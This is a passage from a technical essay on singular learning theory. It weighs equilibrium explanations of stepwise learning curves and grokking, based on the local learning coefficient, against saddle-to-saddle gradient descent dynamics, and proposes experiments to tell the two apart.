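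The effect of $\alpha$ fits the theory less well. According to the paper, a larger $\alpha$ gives the agent more incentive to leave the first phase. The difference in regret is then larger, so the leading terms of the crossover formula predict an earlier switch. In the fit, raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 instead delays the switch by about 69 steps. This doesn't refute the equilibrium account, because the constant terms might also depend on $\alpha$.

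The first phase is also probably not a minimum. An agent that moves up or left at random wastes moves by going up into the wall when it is in the top row. Any small change to the weights that made it more likely to go left there would reduce regret. If such a change exists, the first phase is a slow region or a saddle, and the theorem for local minima does not apply to it.

### Grokking goes the other way

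Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* describes it as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower LLC and nearly equal training loss.

The paper derives closed-form coefficients for networks with one hidden layer of $K$ units that square their input. For addition modulo $p$, such a network has $3pK$ weights, and a generic exact solution has

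$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

as long as $K$ is not too large. This is half the parameter count minus one half per hidden unit, since the only freedom left is to rescale each unit. With $p=53$ and $K=100$, it is 7,900 compared with 7,950 for a regular model. Solutions with much lower coefficients have to be special, for example by using fewer distinct units. Under further conditions, the number of units they use then replaces $K$ in the formula.

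LLC estimates computed from the training data tracked the onset of generalisation and correlated with the severity of grokking, which supports the picture of two competing basins. But the crossover formula doesn't explain why the network memorises first, because when two solutions have equal training loss, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower coefficient as soon as the formula applies. The paper attributes the delay in generalisation to optimisation.

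*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long the delay before a transition lasts. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the relation was consistent in direction but weak. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the sign of the relation depended on the method used to detect transitions. A weak result is little evidence against an equilibrium account, because in the theory of thermal escape the height of the barrier determines the waiting time, and nobody had measured the barriers.

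### Where and at what temperature

The estimator settings used for these curves differ greatly. The last column gives $\gamma/t$, the curvature at which a direction contributes half its maximum to the estimate if the chain has reached equilibrium. Because the losses have different units, only large differences in this column are informative.

| Curve | $t$ | $\gamma$ | Half-counted curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
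| Toy model of superposition | 145 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 22 | 100 | 5 |
| Regression, Hoogland and colleagues | 67 | 67 | 1 |
| Regression, Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Gridworld | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |

The chains for the toy model and for Carroll and colleagues were too short to reach these values. The formula for unfinished chains gives real thresholds near 0.03 and 0.1.

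Each curve uses a single temperature, although Hoogland and colleagues tried several when tuning the sampler on final checkpoints. All the curves also include checkpoints between plateaus, where the network is not at a minimum. The estimates on the toy model's plateaus are the best founded, because the researchers know which critical points the network is near. Even there, some of the negative estimates described earlier came from the most degenerate polygons.

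### From saddle to saddle

Gradient descent dynamics can explain the staircases without a posterior. A network that leaves some hidden units unused computes the same function as a smaller network. The smaller network's best solution is often a saddle point of the larger network's loss, because using another unit would lower the loss. Gradient descent from small weights approaches such a saddle, slows down, leaves along the downhill direction and approaches the next one. Each move lowers the loss and uses more weights, which tends to raise the learning coefficient.

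Deep linear networks show this exactly. Levine reviews a result by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli that the learning dynamics separate into independent modes, one for each singular value $s$ of the correlation between inputs and outputs. With two layers, each mode follows the same equation as the two-weight example in the section on early stopping, so it stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly. If the modes start small and rise at well-separated times, the loss falls in steps.

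The theory for nonlinear networks is less complete. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz proved a similar staircase in 2023 for two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few inputs. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses only the first escape, finds that the deeper layers are biased towards low rank there, and cites experiments for the later plateaus. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that the pattern continues throughout training is still an open problem, especially in deeper networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the picture as most applicable early in training and in simple settings. In larger networks, noisy effects involving many neurons at once mix with or replace the jumps.

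This account also has trouble explaining the stages in which the learning coefficient falls in Hoogland and colleagues' transformers, because in its standard form complexity only increases.

### Telling the two apart

The crossover formula and gradient descent dynamics predict different timings. In the crossover formula, learning a mode of strength $s$ lowers the squared-error loss by $s^2/2$, so for the same increase in $\lambda$, the required $n/\log n$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. Gradient descent needs a time roughly proportional to $1/s$. A mode ten times weaker would therefore need about 100 times the $n/\log n$ under the crossover formula, but only 8 times the training time under gradient descent if both modes start at $10^{-6}$ and the stronger one has $s=1$.

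A single training run cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows how $n$ should grow with the number of steps, and a suitable choice can reproduce any sequence of times. The following experiments don't have this freedom:

- Shrink the initial weights. Gradient descent then stays longer on each plateau, and making one mode smaller than another can reverse the order in which they appear. The posterior does not depend on where training started.
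- Double the batch size at the same learning rate. If $n=BS$ controls the transitions, they should come after roughly half as many steps. If training time controls them, the number of steps should hardly change.
- Start at the complex solution with little data. In the toy model with 300 examples, the free energy formula favours the 5-gon over the 6-gon by about 170 to 1. A learner near equilibrium would go back to the 5-gon, although its loss is higher. Gradient descent would stay.
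- Change the coefficient of one solution while keeping both losses equal, and see whether training chooses the other one more often.

*Patterning* comes closest to the last experiment. It uses a bracket-matching task on which two different algorithms fit all the training data. Re-weighting the data to raise the estimated LLC of one algorithm changed the proportion of trained transformers that used each. This is better evidence than an LLC curve, because the theory predicted the direction of the intervention's effect. But re-weighting also changes the gradients from the first step, so a dynamical account might predict the same shift. *Patterning* presents it as a hypothesis, not a theorem, that SGD finds the solutions favoured by the posterior.

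### Levine's open problem

Levine poses the connection between the two accounts as an open problem, "Opposing staircases", for the deep linear network, where one can calculate both sides. Each plateau is a saddle at which the network has learned only the $k$ strongest modes. The LLC is undefined there, so the task is to find the right replacement, compute it at each saddle, and prove or refute that it increases as the loss falls.

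Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent with which a volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The volume is that of the nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below. This exponent is at most 1 at any saddle, because the loss near a saddle equals the saddle's value along a surface of dimension $d-1$, and the volume includes a layer around this surface with a thickness of at least order $\varepsilon$. In a two-layer linear network, the exponent is exactly 1 at every saddle and changes only at the final minimum.

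A more promising choice is to drop the unlearned modes from the target, as Chen and Murfet do with their effective distribution. The saddle is then a true minimum of the modified loss. For a two-layer network with $q$ inputs, $q$ hidden units and $q$ outputs, counting constraints gives

$$\lambda_k=\frac{q^2}{2}-\frac{(q-k)^2}{8}$$

when $q-k$ is even. With $q=100$, it climbs from 3,750 before any mode is learned to 5,000 at the end. Under this definition the opposing staircase exists, and gradient descent climbs it without any noise or posterior.

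Levine also proposes a first check, which is to run the standard estimator along a simulated staircase. The result would need careful reading. At a saddle, a mode of strength $s$ that the network has not learned produces curvatures of $+s$ and $-s$ for each hidden unit still free. By the quadratic formula, each such pair changes the estimate by

$$-\frac{t^2s^2}{\gamma^2-t^2s^2}$$

as long as $ts<\gamma$. At $ts=\gamma/2$ this is $-1/3$, so with 100 free units a single unlearned mode lowers the estimate by 33. Learning the mode removes that negative contribution, and the estimate would rise for this reason alone. If $ts$ exceeds $\gamma$, the tether no longer holds the chain at the saddle, and the sampler begins to learn the mode itself.
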